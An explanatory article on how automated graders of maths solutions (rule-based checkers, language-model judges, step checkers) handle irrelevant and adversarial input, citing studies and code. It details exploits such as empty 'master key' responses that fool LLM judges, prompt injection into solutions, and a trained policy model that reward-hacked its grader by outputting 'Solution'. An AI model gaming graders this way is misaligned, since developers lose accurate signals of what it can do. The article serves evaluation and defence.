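# How Automated Graders of Mathematical and Reasoning Solutions Respond to Irrelevant and Adversarial Input

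## What automated graders check and what they should ignore

An automated grader is a program that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns a verdict or a score. Schools and universities are trying these programs on students' work. Researchers use them to score AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing models. AI developers use them in training, where the score becomes the reward used to adjust the model. The research literature calls them verifiers, judges or reward models, depending on the job.

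Every written solution contains more than mathematics. It has a layout and a tone, and it may include padding or a remark to the examiner. Most of this should not affect the mark. Whether it does depends first on how much of the solution the grader reads. A simple problem can show how graders differ. If a 240-litre tank drains at 15 litres a minute, how long does it take to empty? The answer is 240 ÷ 15 = 16 minutes.

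### Four kinds of grader

The simplest kind is the rule-based answer checker. It extracts the final answer from the solution, ignores the rest, and uses prewritten rules to compare that answer with a reference answer (the known correct one). Some of these programs do little more than compare strings. Others parse the notation and can determine that 32/2 equals 16. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, point out that such rules handle units poorly and that a checker may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". It may likewise fail to match "960 seconds" with "16 minutes" in the tank problem.

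A language-model answer checker makes the same comparison, using a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) instead of the rules. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write it as a function J(q, a\*, o) → {YES, NO}, where q is the question, a\* the reference answer and o the response under test. Such a model can work out that 960 seconds are 16 minutes without a special rule. But the response is now part of the model's input, along with the question and the grading instructions, so any word of it can influence the verdict. Generative checkers write text before or as their verdict, often a chain of reasoning, while discriminative checkers output the verdict directly.

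Step checkers, which machine-learning researchers usually call process reward models (PRMs), grade the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) write the score of step i as rᵢ = PRM(q, s≤ᵢ), which means that the checker sees the question and every step up to and including the current one, but no reference answer. The step scores must then be combined into one score for the solution, and the rule for doing so depends on what the scores mean. Tiwari and colleagues take the last score for a checker from the Skywork family, which estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, and the lowest score for one from the Qwen family, which looks for the first error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the steps of a three-step solution to the tank problem score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. The last-score rule returns 0.8 despite the doubtful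 second step, whereas the lowest-score rule returns that step's score, 0.2.

The last kind, mark-awarding graders, are language models that read a whole solution and give it marks, often using a rubric. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests them on the 0–7 scale of mathematical olympiads, both with a reference solution and marking scheme and with only the problem and the candidate's work. In *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025), the system derives a rubric for each problem from reference solutions. A mark-awarding grader has to judge both whether a solution has a flaw and how much the flaw matters. When Ospanov and colleagues planted errors in correct proofs to build their test set, they penalised gaps in fundamental steps more heavily, because such a gap usually loses marks on later criteria too.

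### Where graders are in use

Sir Ian Bauckham, chief regulator of England's exams body Ofqual, told MPs that AI is not ready for "sole marking" of students' work because it still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. He did see a use for it in spotting odd patterns in examiners' marking. Jisc, which supports technology in UK colleges and universities, ran a year of pilots with educators and students from 38 of these institutions. FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach* reports that participants found the tools most effective and least risky for formative work, meaning feedback during a course. They also found that the tools marked more accurately and consistently when teachers explicitly wrote down their expectations from the start. Neither account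 is specific to mathematics.

Answer checkers can grade benchmarks with short answers, but proofs need marking, and expert markers are expensive. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied a grader named ProofAutoGrader to 840 solutions by 14 public models that human experts had already marked, and found high correlation with the experts. The correlation was 0.87 over a larger pool of 170 internal models. They still advise using the grader alongside human checking where individual marks have to be accurate. This seems right, because a correlation across models compares their average marks, and errors on single solutions can cancel out in an average.

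In reinforcement learning, the grader's output is used to train the model that wrote the solution, called the policy model. Zhao and colleagues convert YES to a reward of 1 and NO to a reward of 0, and training makes rewarded kinds of response more likely. Step checkers are also used in training, and they help a finished model choose among several lines of reasoning while it works on a problem. There are so many solutions that people can read only a sample, so an error in the grader can go unnoticed for a long time.

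### Invariance and sensitivity

Robustness in a grader has two halves. Let G be the grader, s a solution, and e an edit that turns s into e(s).

- Invariance: G(e(s)) = G(s) whenever e leaves the correctness of s unchanged.
- Sensitivity: G(e(s)) < G(s) whenever e makes a correct solution wrong.

Requiring exactly the same grade before and after a harmless edit suits a grader that answers yes or no. For a grader that returns a decimal score, Tiwari and colleagues say the score should barely change after a harmless edit and drop sharply after a harmful one.

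Testing by paired edits is older than the graders. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed the method from software engineering to test language programs in general, including commercial services that rate the sentiment of text. Their invariance tests make a change that should not matter, such as swapping one place name for another in a complaint to an airline. Their directional tests make a change with a known effect, such as adding "You are lame." to the complaint, which should not make the rating more positive. On one commercial service, changing the location altered the output in 20.8% of cases. The tester does not need to know the right output for any single text, only how the outputs for two texts should relate. Nobody therefore has to mark the original solution to test a grader's invariance, as long as someone can vouch that the edit is harmless.

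Invariance alone does not make a grader useful. A grader that accepts everything, so that G(s) = 1 for every s, passes every invariance test because no edit can change its output, but it also accepts the wrong answer of 18 minutes for the tank problem. A grader that rejects everything is equally invariant, and it can still score fairly well on a summary statistic. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) included such a grader as a baseline. It agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision on 71.5% of a sample of 200 olympiad proofs because most of the proofs were failures.

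Work on image classifiers suggests that making a grader better at ignoring irrelevant changes may make it worse at noticing relevant ones. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that neural networks are too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to their task and too invariant to many that are relevant. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) then showed that a defence against excessive sensitivity can worsen excessive invariance. They tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep its correct output under any change below a certain size. They made changes below that size that aimed to turn one digit into another in human eyes. The classifier agreed with human viewers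 on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand.

The size of a change to an image is a poor guide to whether its correct label changes. Altering a few pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, while a large change to the background may leave the digit the same. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a measure of distance that matches the true labels is as hard as solving the classification problem itself. The result applies to mathematical solutions only by analogy, but the analogy is close. Changing "16 minutes" to "18 minutes" alters one character and makes a correct answer wrong, while changing it to "960 seconds" alters most of the characters and leaves the answer correct. A developer who trains a grader to ignore edits of only a few characters is therefore training it to overlook wrong answers.

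### The tank problem, answered six ways

How a grader should respond to an edit depends on its task. The table shows how each kind of grader should respond to six solutions of the tank problem. Rule-based and language-model answer checkers share a column because they have the same task.

| Solution | Answer checker | Step checker | Mark-awarding grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 ÷ 15 = 16, so 16 minutes | Accept | High scores | Full marks |
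| 240 ÷ 15 = 16 and 16 × 60 = 960, so 960 seconds | Accept | High scores | Full marks, unless the question asks for minutes |
| "16 or 18 minutes" | Reject | Low score where the 18 comes in | Less than full marks |
| 240 − 15 = 225, √225 = 15, 15 + 1 = 16, so 16 minutes | Accept | Low score from the square root onwards | At most a mark for the answer |
| 240 ÷ 15 = 18, so 18 minutes, with a plea for leniency | Reject | Low score at the division, plea or no plea | The same mark as without the plea |
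| The single word "Solution" | Reject | No credit | No marks |

All the arithmetic in the solution with the square root is correct, and 225 is the number of litres left after one minute, but taking its square root has nothing to do with draining a tank. A step checker that looks for calculation errors will find none, so to mark this solution down it must also check whether each step is relevant. The answer checker rightly accepts the solution because it is meant to check only the final answer. For this reason, Ospanov and colleagues call final-answer correctness a limited proxy for reasoning. Many proof problems also have no final answer to check.

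The word "Solution" in the table belongs to a family of empty responses, now known as master keys, that some language-model answer checkers accept on many different problems, though a person would reject it without thinking. How a step checker should score the word depends on what the checker is meant to measure, because the word contains no error but makes no progress. A checker that looks only for the first error has no obvious reason to mark it down, but one that estimates the chance of success should.

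### When it is unclear what counts as irrelevant

Both halves of the definition require someone to know whether an edit changes correctness. This is usually clear for the final answer, but less so for the reasoning. In a study in *IMProofBench (2025)*, a benchmark of research-level proofs, several evaluators independently graded the same 43 questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. Some disagreements arose because one evaluator did not know that a theorem cited in the solution exists and applies.

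The most common dispute is over clarity. If an examiner gives a mark for a clear explanation, a rewrite that muddles the explanation should lose that mark. Notation can matter too, and Ospanov and colleagues included imprecise notation among the flaws they planted in proofs to make them lose marks. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey by Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), defines a language-model judge as R = P(X, C), where X is the work under evaluation and C is the context, including the criteria. Whether an edit is harmless depends on C. If three sentences about the importance of water are added to the tank solution, its accuracy mark should stay the same, but it may fairly lose a mark for concision. It should not gain a mark under any sensible scheme.

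People disagree more about how to grade hedged answers. "16 or 18" contains the right number, and a lenient marker may feel that it deserves some credit. But giving full credit would reward guessing. If a grader accepts any list that includes the reference answer, a student who writes down every whole number from 1 to 30 scores higher than one who does the division and makes a mistake. In "18, no, that is wrong, 16", the writer has withdrawn the 18 and committed to the 16, so a grader should not treat this answer the same way as "16 or 18".

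An answer checker accepts "16 minutes" with no working. Whether a mark-awarding grader should accept it depends partly on what the question asked for, since in an olympiad proof the working is the whole task. It also depends on how easy the answer is to guess. The tank problem needs one division, which most people can do in their heads, so a grader can infer little from missing working.

Human disagreement limits how precisely we can test a grader that awards marks. Ospanov and colleagues' two expert annotators gave identical marks to 58% of 48 solutions and came within one mark on 85%. A shift of one mark after a harmless edit to a single solution therefore proves little. A shift in the average across many solutions is stronger evidence, because the annotators' disagreements mostly cancelled out, leaving an average difference of only 0.08 of a mark. If padding raised the average by half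 a mark over a few hundred pairs of original and padded solutions, ordinary differences of opinion could hardly explain it.

### Four sources of trouble

Irrelevant text gets into solutions in different ways, and a weakness in a grader that is harmless in one setting can be ruinous in another. The mildest source is accident, as when a student runs out of time after writing the heading "Solution" or pads an answer out of nervousness. The student isn't trying to change the mark, so the effect depends only on how often such text occurs and how the grader responds to it.

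The next kind of student knows that a program will do the marking but knows nothing about how it works, and guesses at what might raise the mark. This student might try confident phrasing, technical vocabulary, or two answers instead of one, but gets few attempts and learns little from each.

An attacker who knows the grader can do much more. Knowing the grading prompt makes it easier to write a prompt injection, an instruction to the grader placed inside the solution. With a copy of the model, the attacker can compute which changes to the text raise the score. Tiwari and colleagues run such a search in their tests. It produces strings that no person would naturally write, and they treat the result as a measure of the worst case.

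The last source is unintentional. A training process can find responses that fool the grader using only the rewards, without any knowledge of how the grader works. It samples an enormous number of responses and reinforces those that score well, whether or not the mathematics is right. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward goes up but the number of problems solved does not. Zhao and colleagues found the master key "Solution" this way, after a policy model had begun to write it in place of solutions.

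A grader that a school could reasonably trust may still be unfit to train a model, because training can involve far more attempts to fool it. Suppose each irrelevant string has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of fooling the grader. Someone who tries ten strings has about a 1% chance of finding one that works, while a process that tries 5,000 has a chance of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. These figures are only a sketch, since real strings are not independent and real training does not search at random.

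### Measuring the errors

Four rates describe most of what researchers report about graders. Suppose a grader marks 200 solutions, 120 of them correct and 80 wrong. It accepts 108 of the correct solutions and 4 of the wrong ones. Someone then adds irrelevant text to each wrong solution, and the grader now accepts 28 of them. The table gives the rates for this grader and for the two useless graders described earlier.

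| Measure | Definition | Example grader | Accepts everything | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Correct solutions accepted ÷ all correct solutions | 108/120 = 90% | 100% | 0% |
| False positive rate | Wrong solutions accepted ÷ all wrong solutions | 4/80 = 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Precision | Correct solutions accepted ÷ all solutions accepted | 108/112 = 96% | 120/200 = 60% | Undefined |
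| Attack success rate | Wrong solutions accepted after the attack ÷ all wrong solutions attacked | 28/80 = 35% | 100% | 0% |

Empty responses such as "Solution" count as wrong solutions. If a grader returns a score, these rates can be calculated only after choosing a pass mark, which Grayzel sets at 6 out of 7.

Precision is the rate that most easily misleads, because it depends on the share of solutions that are correct as well as on the grader. On a harder set of 200 problems with only 20 correct solutions, the example grader would accept 18 correct solutions and 9 wrong ones if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same. Its precision would fall from 96% to 67%.

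There is also a trade-off between precision and recall. Grayzel combined three inexpensive language models into one grader of olympiad proofs and tested two rules on 1,000 proofs. Requiring at least two of the three models to pass a proof gave 91.2% recall and 74.4% precision. Requiring all three raised precision to 85.5% and lowered recall to 77.7%. Grayzel recommends the stricter rule where false positives are a serious problem. Even under that rule, human markers had failed about one in seven of the proofs that the grader passed.

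The attack success rate should be reported with the false positive rate. In the example, the grader already accepted 5% of the wrong solutions before the attack, so the added text raised acceptance by 30 percentage points, and reporting only "35%" would overstate its effect. The rate is also specific to one grader and one attack. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of attack on the graders they studied, and a low rate for one kind does not show how a grader would respond to an untested string.

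## Rule-based programs that check final answers

A rule-based answer checker discards almost everything in a solution before comparing answers. This usually includes the reasoning, along with any flattery, padding or instructions to the grader. The way the solution presents its final answer can still change the verdict. In ordinary use, formatting is therefore the main irrelevant input, and the most common error is rejecting a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

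### From solution to verdict

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, an open-source checker for language-model output, works in three stages. It first searches the response for a final answer, trying text patterns in order from the most specific answer format to the loosest. If a pattern matches in several places, the program starts with the last match. In the second stage, it cleans up the match and converts it into an expression for SymPy, a computer-algebra library, turning "10 cm" into 10 and "10%" into 0.1. If the conversion fails, the program tries another match.

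The third stage compares the expression with the reference answer, starting with the simplest tests. The program checks whether the two strings are identical, then whether the expressions have the same structure, as a + b and b + a do. It can also compare numerical values to a set precision, or subtract one expression from the other and check whether the difference simplifies to zero. For example, it treats √8 and 2√2 as equal because √8 − 2√2 = 0.

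Other checkers do much less. The one in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025) keeps only the last 300 characters of the response and takes whatever follows the last "Answer:". It deletes spaces and a list of words that includes "hours" and "minutes", then compares strings. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* simplifies a checker written for the Qwen2.5-Math models. It looks for an answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that many models put around their final answer, then for a phrase such as "the answer is". If it finds neither, it takes the last number in the text.

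The table traces eight endings to the tank problem through the code of both programs, with 16 as the reference answer.

| End of the solution | Correct verdict | NVIDIA | ModelScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: 16 minutes | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Answer: 16 minutes. (with a full stop) | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Answer: 960 seconds | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Answer: 16 minutes, then "Checked 3 times" on a new line | Accept | Accept | Reject |
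| Answer: 16 hours | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Answer: 18 or 16 minutes | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Answer: 18 = 16 minutes | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Answer: 1600 minutes | Reject | Reject | Accept |

The NVIDIA checker rejects "16." because it does not delete full stops and so treats "16." and "16" as different strings. Both programs also mishandle units. When the correct answer is 16 minutes, they reject 960 seconds because they do not convert units, and accept 16 hours because they ignore them.

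ModelScope's checker takes the last number in a response, so it rejects a correct solution that ends with "Checked 3 times". The same rule makes the result for a hedged answer depend on the order of the guesses, so "18 or 16" passes and "16 or 18" does not. The NVIDIA checker accepts "18 = 16" because it keeps only what follows the last equals sign. ModelScope's checker accepts 1600 because it allows for percentages by also accepting the reference answer multiplied or divided by 100, even when the question doesn't involve a percentage.

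Both programs reject the single word "Solution" because it contains no answer to extract. A plea for leniency before the answer line does not affect the NVIDIA checker. But a plea of more than 300 characters after that line would push the answer out of the part the checker reads, and the checker would reject even a correct solution.

### How often correct answers fail

Huang and colleagues measured these errors on 8,000 responses to problems from four datasets used in training. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, labelled whether each response matched the reference answer. Two people checked 1,000 labels, some from a fifth dataset, and agreed with the model almost completely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers then ran three rule-based checkers on the responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open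 model. The table gives recall, the share of correct answers that each checker accepted.

| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (string matching) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math (parses notation) | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Math-Verify (parses notation) | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

Huang and colleagues give 86% as the average recall of rule-based checkers, but only the string matcher's recall is close to that. The checkers that parse notation reject about half as many correct answers, though these still include some that a mathematics teacher would accept at once. One rejected response gave an angle as 45° where the reference answer was π/4. Another gave n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference answer used the binomial symbol for "n choose 4".

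Recall also falls as the solving model gets stronger. For the two models in the study that reason at length, Math-Verify's recall averaged 92%, well below its recall for the weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers are more difficult to match by rule. If so, these checkers underestimate the accuracy of the best models most. Recall is much lower outside mathematics, between 35% and 58% on a set of general science questions.

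On the four mathematical datasets, precision was above 99% in almost every case and lowest for Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1, at 98.8%. High precision is easier to reach when the responses come from a strong model, because there are few wrong answers for a checker to accept. If 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, a checker with 90% recall and 99% precision still accepts about 7 of the 200 wrong ones, or 3.6%. The responses also came from models that were trying to solve the problems, so the result is weak evidence about how checkers handle responses written to exploit their rules.

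Two checkers can give the same responses very different scores. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a blog post, compares three ways of scoring the same 4,000 responses from Qwen3-8B to MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems. A string matcher that looked only for "Answer:" near the end gave 18.55%. Adding a search for boxed answers raised the score to 78.15%, and switching to Math-Verify raised it to 96.35%. The prompt had asked for an "Answer:" line, but the model had learned in training to box its answers. More than three-quarters of the difference came from finding the answer, and the rest from recognising equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. No person marked these responses, so the highest score is not necessarily the most accurate, but the precision measured by Huang and colleagues suggests that most of the additional answers accepted were correct.

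The post also describes a version of the model trained to write more concisely, which happened to use plainer notation. Its score rose to 84.97% under the first string matcher but fell to 93.00% under Math-Verify. From the string matcher's scores alone, a reader would conclude that the training had greatly improved the model's mathematics. Most of the drop under Math-Verify disappeared once the scoring also searched for "Answer:" lines, so the drop, like the rise, was largely due to format.

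Public rankings have suffered from the same problem. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company's leaderboard had required models to state their answers in one set sentence. Rescoring all 3,751 models with Math-Verify raised the average score by 4.66 points. Scores for the DeepSeek family almost tripled, because those models usually put their answers in boxes that the old program could not read.

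Zhao and colleagues found that Math-Verify gave the right verdict on 66.95% of the responses in VerifyBench, a benchmark for answer checkers, and 76.00% on a harder version. GPT-4o scored 94.15% and 84.30%. VerifyBench includes multiple-choice letters and answers in words as well as numbers and expressions, but Math-Verify's default settings extract only mathematical expressions. The 66.95% therefore partly reflects how many kinds of answer the program can handle, and is consistent with its much higher recall on mathematical datasets.

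### Getting a wrong answer accepted

The obvious way to exploit an answer checker is to give several answers, but whether this works depends on which answer the program takes. If it takes only the last boxed answer, a response that boxes every whole number from 1 to 30 is graded as a single guess of 30. This rule also accepts honest corrections, because the corrected answer comes last. ModelScope's program takes the last boxed answer, but for answers introduced by "the answer is", it takes the first. A student who writes "The answer is 18" and correctly changes it to 16 on the next line therefore gets no credit.

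Math-Verify's search is more forgiving. When a match fails to convert, the program tries another, so it can grade an earlier answer if the last one is unreadable. Hugging Face's *Releases* page lists changes in versions 0.7.0 and 0.8.0 to how the program joins and handles several boxed values, so the version used may affect a response's grade.

Graders that use computer algebra can be exploited more subtly, because they may finish work the student left undone. A student who answers the tank problem with "240/15" has set it up correctly but has not done the division, and a checker that evaluates the expression gets 16 and accepts it. This hardly matters when the setup is the hard part, but it matters a great deal when the question is "expand (x − 1)²", because the student can copy the unexpanded expression, which equals the expanded one. An integral copied from the question can also pass if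 the program evaluates it before comparing. Homework systems built on computer algebra, such as STACK, have to deal with this too, since a student can type a command in place of a result.

Math-Verify, Hugging Face's answer checker, rejects an inequality by default when the reference answer is an interval. If the reference is the interval (1, 2), the response "1 < x < 2" fails. The rule stops a model from passing by copying the inequality it was asked to solve, which a model might learn to do in training, according to the documentation. It also rejects correct solutions written as inequalities, even though that notation is valid. Users can switch the rule off.

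cobi-inc's *math grader* uses a broader rule. It requires fractions in their lowest terms, and where the answer is a whole number it requires an exact match. This should stop "240/15", at the price of rejecting "16.0" as well. Hugging Face also recommends stricter settings when Math-Verify supplies rewards for training. These turn off the repair of malformed notation, so that a model has to write its answer properly to earn the reward.

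Developers can search for such weaknesses before using a checker by fuzzing it, which means feeding it many odd inputs to see where it fails. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed checkers of arithmetic answers, tool calls and code. The arithmetic checker was deliberately faulty and accepted any response whose first number was right. It passed 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marker such as "Final answer:" cut this to 28, adding a check for contradictory answers made no further difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance removed the rest. Random search through a fixed set of templates fooled the faulty checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials.

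These figures show how easily a bad rule can be found and exploited, but Ray wrote the bugs on purpose and the problems were very simple. The test of existing software is more informative. Math-Verify accepted all 40 correct responses in a set of 100, and 10 of the 60 that Ray counted as wrong. In all ten, the right value appeared in the prose without the marker that Ray's rules require. Many teachers would accept "that makes 16 minutes" as an answer, so whether these are errors is debatable. A narrower checker built on SymPy accepted all 40 correct responses and none of the 60, but it could parse only 76 of the 100, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. It would probably reject some correct answers in a set with more varied notation.

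### In what sense these checkers are exact

Rule-based checkers partly deserve their reputation for exactness. They give the same response the same verdict every time, except occasionally when a calculation hits a time limit. Anyone can trace a verdict through the code, as in the table above, and correct the rule that produced it.

These programs often compare numbers only approximately. ModelScope's code treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than about one part in 10,000, so it would accept 20,001 on a counting problem whose answer is 20,000. The default tolerance in HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* is one part in a billion, which would catch this error but would also reject a decimal rounded to five places. Cleaning up the notation can cause worse errors. ModelScope's list of units to delete includes the single letters h, m and t, so the program reduces the algebraic answer "h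 + 3" to "+3".

Even a perfect comparison would check only the final answer. The tank solution with the irrelevant square root therefore passes, and an otherwise flawless derivation fails if its author miscopied the last line. The precision that Huang and colleagues report concerns only whether final answers match, so it doesn't measure how many accepted solutions contain sound mathematics.

Checking only the final answer mostly helps rule-based programs handle irrelevant text. They can't be persuaded, and their remaining weaknesses are specific rules that a developer can find and repair. However, they reject some correct answers written in unfamiliar notation, so some developers use a language model to recheck the answers that the rules reject.

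## Language models that check final answers

Huang and colleagues had language models recheck the answers that Math-Verify rejected. The best of these models, General-Verifier, raised average recall on the four mathematical datasets from 93% to 99%, and precision stayed at 98% or above.

This arrangement does not protect against empty responses, because a response without an answer fails the rule-based check and goes on to the language model, whose output determines the grade.

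Zhao and colleagues prompt general-purpose models to compare only the final answers, and to return NO if the solution is "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous". The question, the response (under the heading "Solution Process") and the reference answer follow these instructions. If a student answers the tank problem with the word "Solution", the model receives the question, that word and the reference answer, 16. Under the instructions, it should clearly return NO.

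### Ten responses with no content

Zhao and colleagues tested ten master keys: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, the phrases "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each key as the response to every problem in five benchmarks and had 12 graders judge these responses. No key contains an answer, so every YES from a grader is a false positive.

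Three of the benchmarks are mathematical. GSM8K has 1,319 school arithmetic word problems, MATH has 5,000 harder high-school problems, and AIME has 933 problems from an American competition, dating from 1983 to 2024. The table gives the false positive rate averaged over the ten keys. It omits two graders that Zhao and colleagues trained to resist master keys. Those graders accepted practically none of the keys on these benchmarks. Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models that other developers trained for grading, and the rest are general-purpose models. The number in a name such as Qwen2.5-72B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

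| Grader | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Most effective key on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | Blank space (92.4%) |
| LLaMA3-8B | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% | Blank space (91.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | "Solution" (88.6%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | Blank space (57.7%) |
| Omni-Judge | 8.5% | 23.4% | 3.7% | Blank space (49.4%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | "Solution" (31.0%) |
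| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step." (42.6%) |
| General-Verifier | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | Blank space (66.8%) |
| o1 | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | "Let's solve this problem step by step." (15.2%) |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | "Thought process:" (0.3%) |

Some of these graders are very accurate on genuine attempts. Qwen2.5-72B correctly judged 94.3% of the responses in VerifyBench and agreed closely with human markers on a separate sample (a kappa of 0.88). If half the responses in VerifyBench are wrong, it accepted at most about 11% of the wrong ones. Yet it accepted 78.7% of the empty responses on MATH, a failure that a developer would not have found by checking only its accuracy on genuine attempts.

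Acceptance rates also varied widely between keys, which the averages don't show. On AIME, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0% of problems, but "Solution" for 0.1% and a full stop for none. GPT-4o was much more likely to accept a phrase than a comma, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space more often than any of the phrases. A grader could therefore easily pass a test that uses only two or three keys and still accept another key as a correct answer.

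Other strings besides these ten also work, so a list of banned phrases would have to be very long. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short sentences and dictionary entries for text close in meaning to the three English keys, and tried six of the results on GPT-4o. It marked "Let's do this step by step." correct on 50.0% of GSM8K problems and "mental process" correct on 16.1%.

A more thorough search for strings that fool a grader can raise its false positive rate further. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in the graders used for training, describes work led by Li that looked for such strings among a grader's own likely outputs. The strings it found pushed the false positive rate above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of grader and dataset. Gupta and Joshi treat this as an upper bound. More realistic additions to a response produced false positive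 rates of 27.5% to 58% on graders built from Llama models and at most 23% on those built from Qwen and Gemma models.

### Larger models are not reliably safer

Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found that the smallest model had the lowest false positive rate. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion, so larger models were not consistently harder to fool.

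The smallest model's result is not a reason to use it as a grader, because its agreement with human markers was close to chance (a kappa of 0.10). The rise among the largest models is more troubling, since developers often choose a large model on the assumption that it will grade more reliably. But the curve comes from a single model family, and the two LLaMA3 models, which differ almost ninefold in size, accepted the keys on MATH about equally often.

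Zhao and colleagues offer a hypothesis for each part of the curve. The smallest model may compare the text literally and reject anything that looks different. Models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters may accept too many responses based on loose similarities, while those of 7 to 14 billion can compare answers properly. The largest may solve the problem themselves and compare their own result with the reference answer, ignoring the response. On the tank problem, such a grader would divide 240 by 15, match the result to the reference answer of 16, and return YES whatever the student had written. Zhao and colleagues had observed Claude 4 doing this occasionally, and other models more rarely. They leave the mechanism to future work.

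### Taking away the question

If a grader makes errors because it solves the problem itself, removing the problem from the prompt should help. Zhao and colleagues deleted the question and left the rest of the prompt almost unchanged. In a separate experiment, they kept the question but asked the model to reason step by step before its verdict (chain of thought), sampled five verdicts and took the majority. The table gives the average false positive rate for each setup with two sizes of Qwen2.5. The last two benchmarks cover general subjects as well as mathematics.

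| Benchmark | 72B, standard | 72B, no question | 72B, reasoning and voting | 7B, standard | 7B, no question | 7B, reasoning and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% | 12.8% | 0.7% | 87.6% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% | 22.1% | 6.1% | 51.6% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 34.6% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% | 15.2% | 2.3% | 23.9% |
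| Average of the five | 66.8% | 11.6% | 50.9% | 12.6% | 1.9% | 40.4% |

Deleting the question almost eliminated the 72B model's false positives on the mathematical benchmarks. Little else in the prompt changed, so this is good evidence that the question causes most of this model's false positives. It doesn't cause all of them, since without the question the 72B model still accepted half of the empty responses on NaturalReasoning. The 7B model also still accepted "Solution" on 22.2% of MATH problems.

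Without the question, the grader lacks the context to interpret the reference answer. If the reference for the tank problem is "16", the grader has no basis for matching it to "960 seconds", which is the same time. Zhao and colleagues recommend the shorter prompt for mathematics but advise caution elsewhere, because open-ended answers often make sense only next to the question. They report only false positives for this prompt, not its effect on recall. The results of Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss of recall in mathematics is tolerable. Their Qwen2.5-7B grader received only the two answers and still accepted between 88% and 95% of correct responses, depending on the dataset.

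### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking the grader to reason first helped the 72B model when averaged over the five benchmarks, but the gain came from AIME and the two general benchmarks. On GSM8K and MATH, the model accepted slightly more empty responses than it did without reasoning. The 7B model got worse on every benchmark. On GSM8K, where it had been one of the safer graders, it accepted 87.6% of the keys when asked to reason first.

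Majority voting reduces errors only when a grader is usually right about a response. If five independent verdicts each have a 10% chance of being a mistaken YES, the majority is mistaken less than 1% of the time. If the chance is 60%, the majority is mistaken 68% of the time. Real verdicts are far from independent, especially when they all come from one model. Even different models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Zhao and colleagues introduced reasoning and voting together, so their results do not show how much each contributed.

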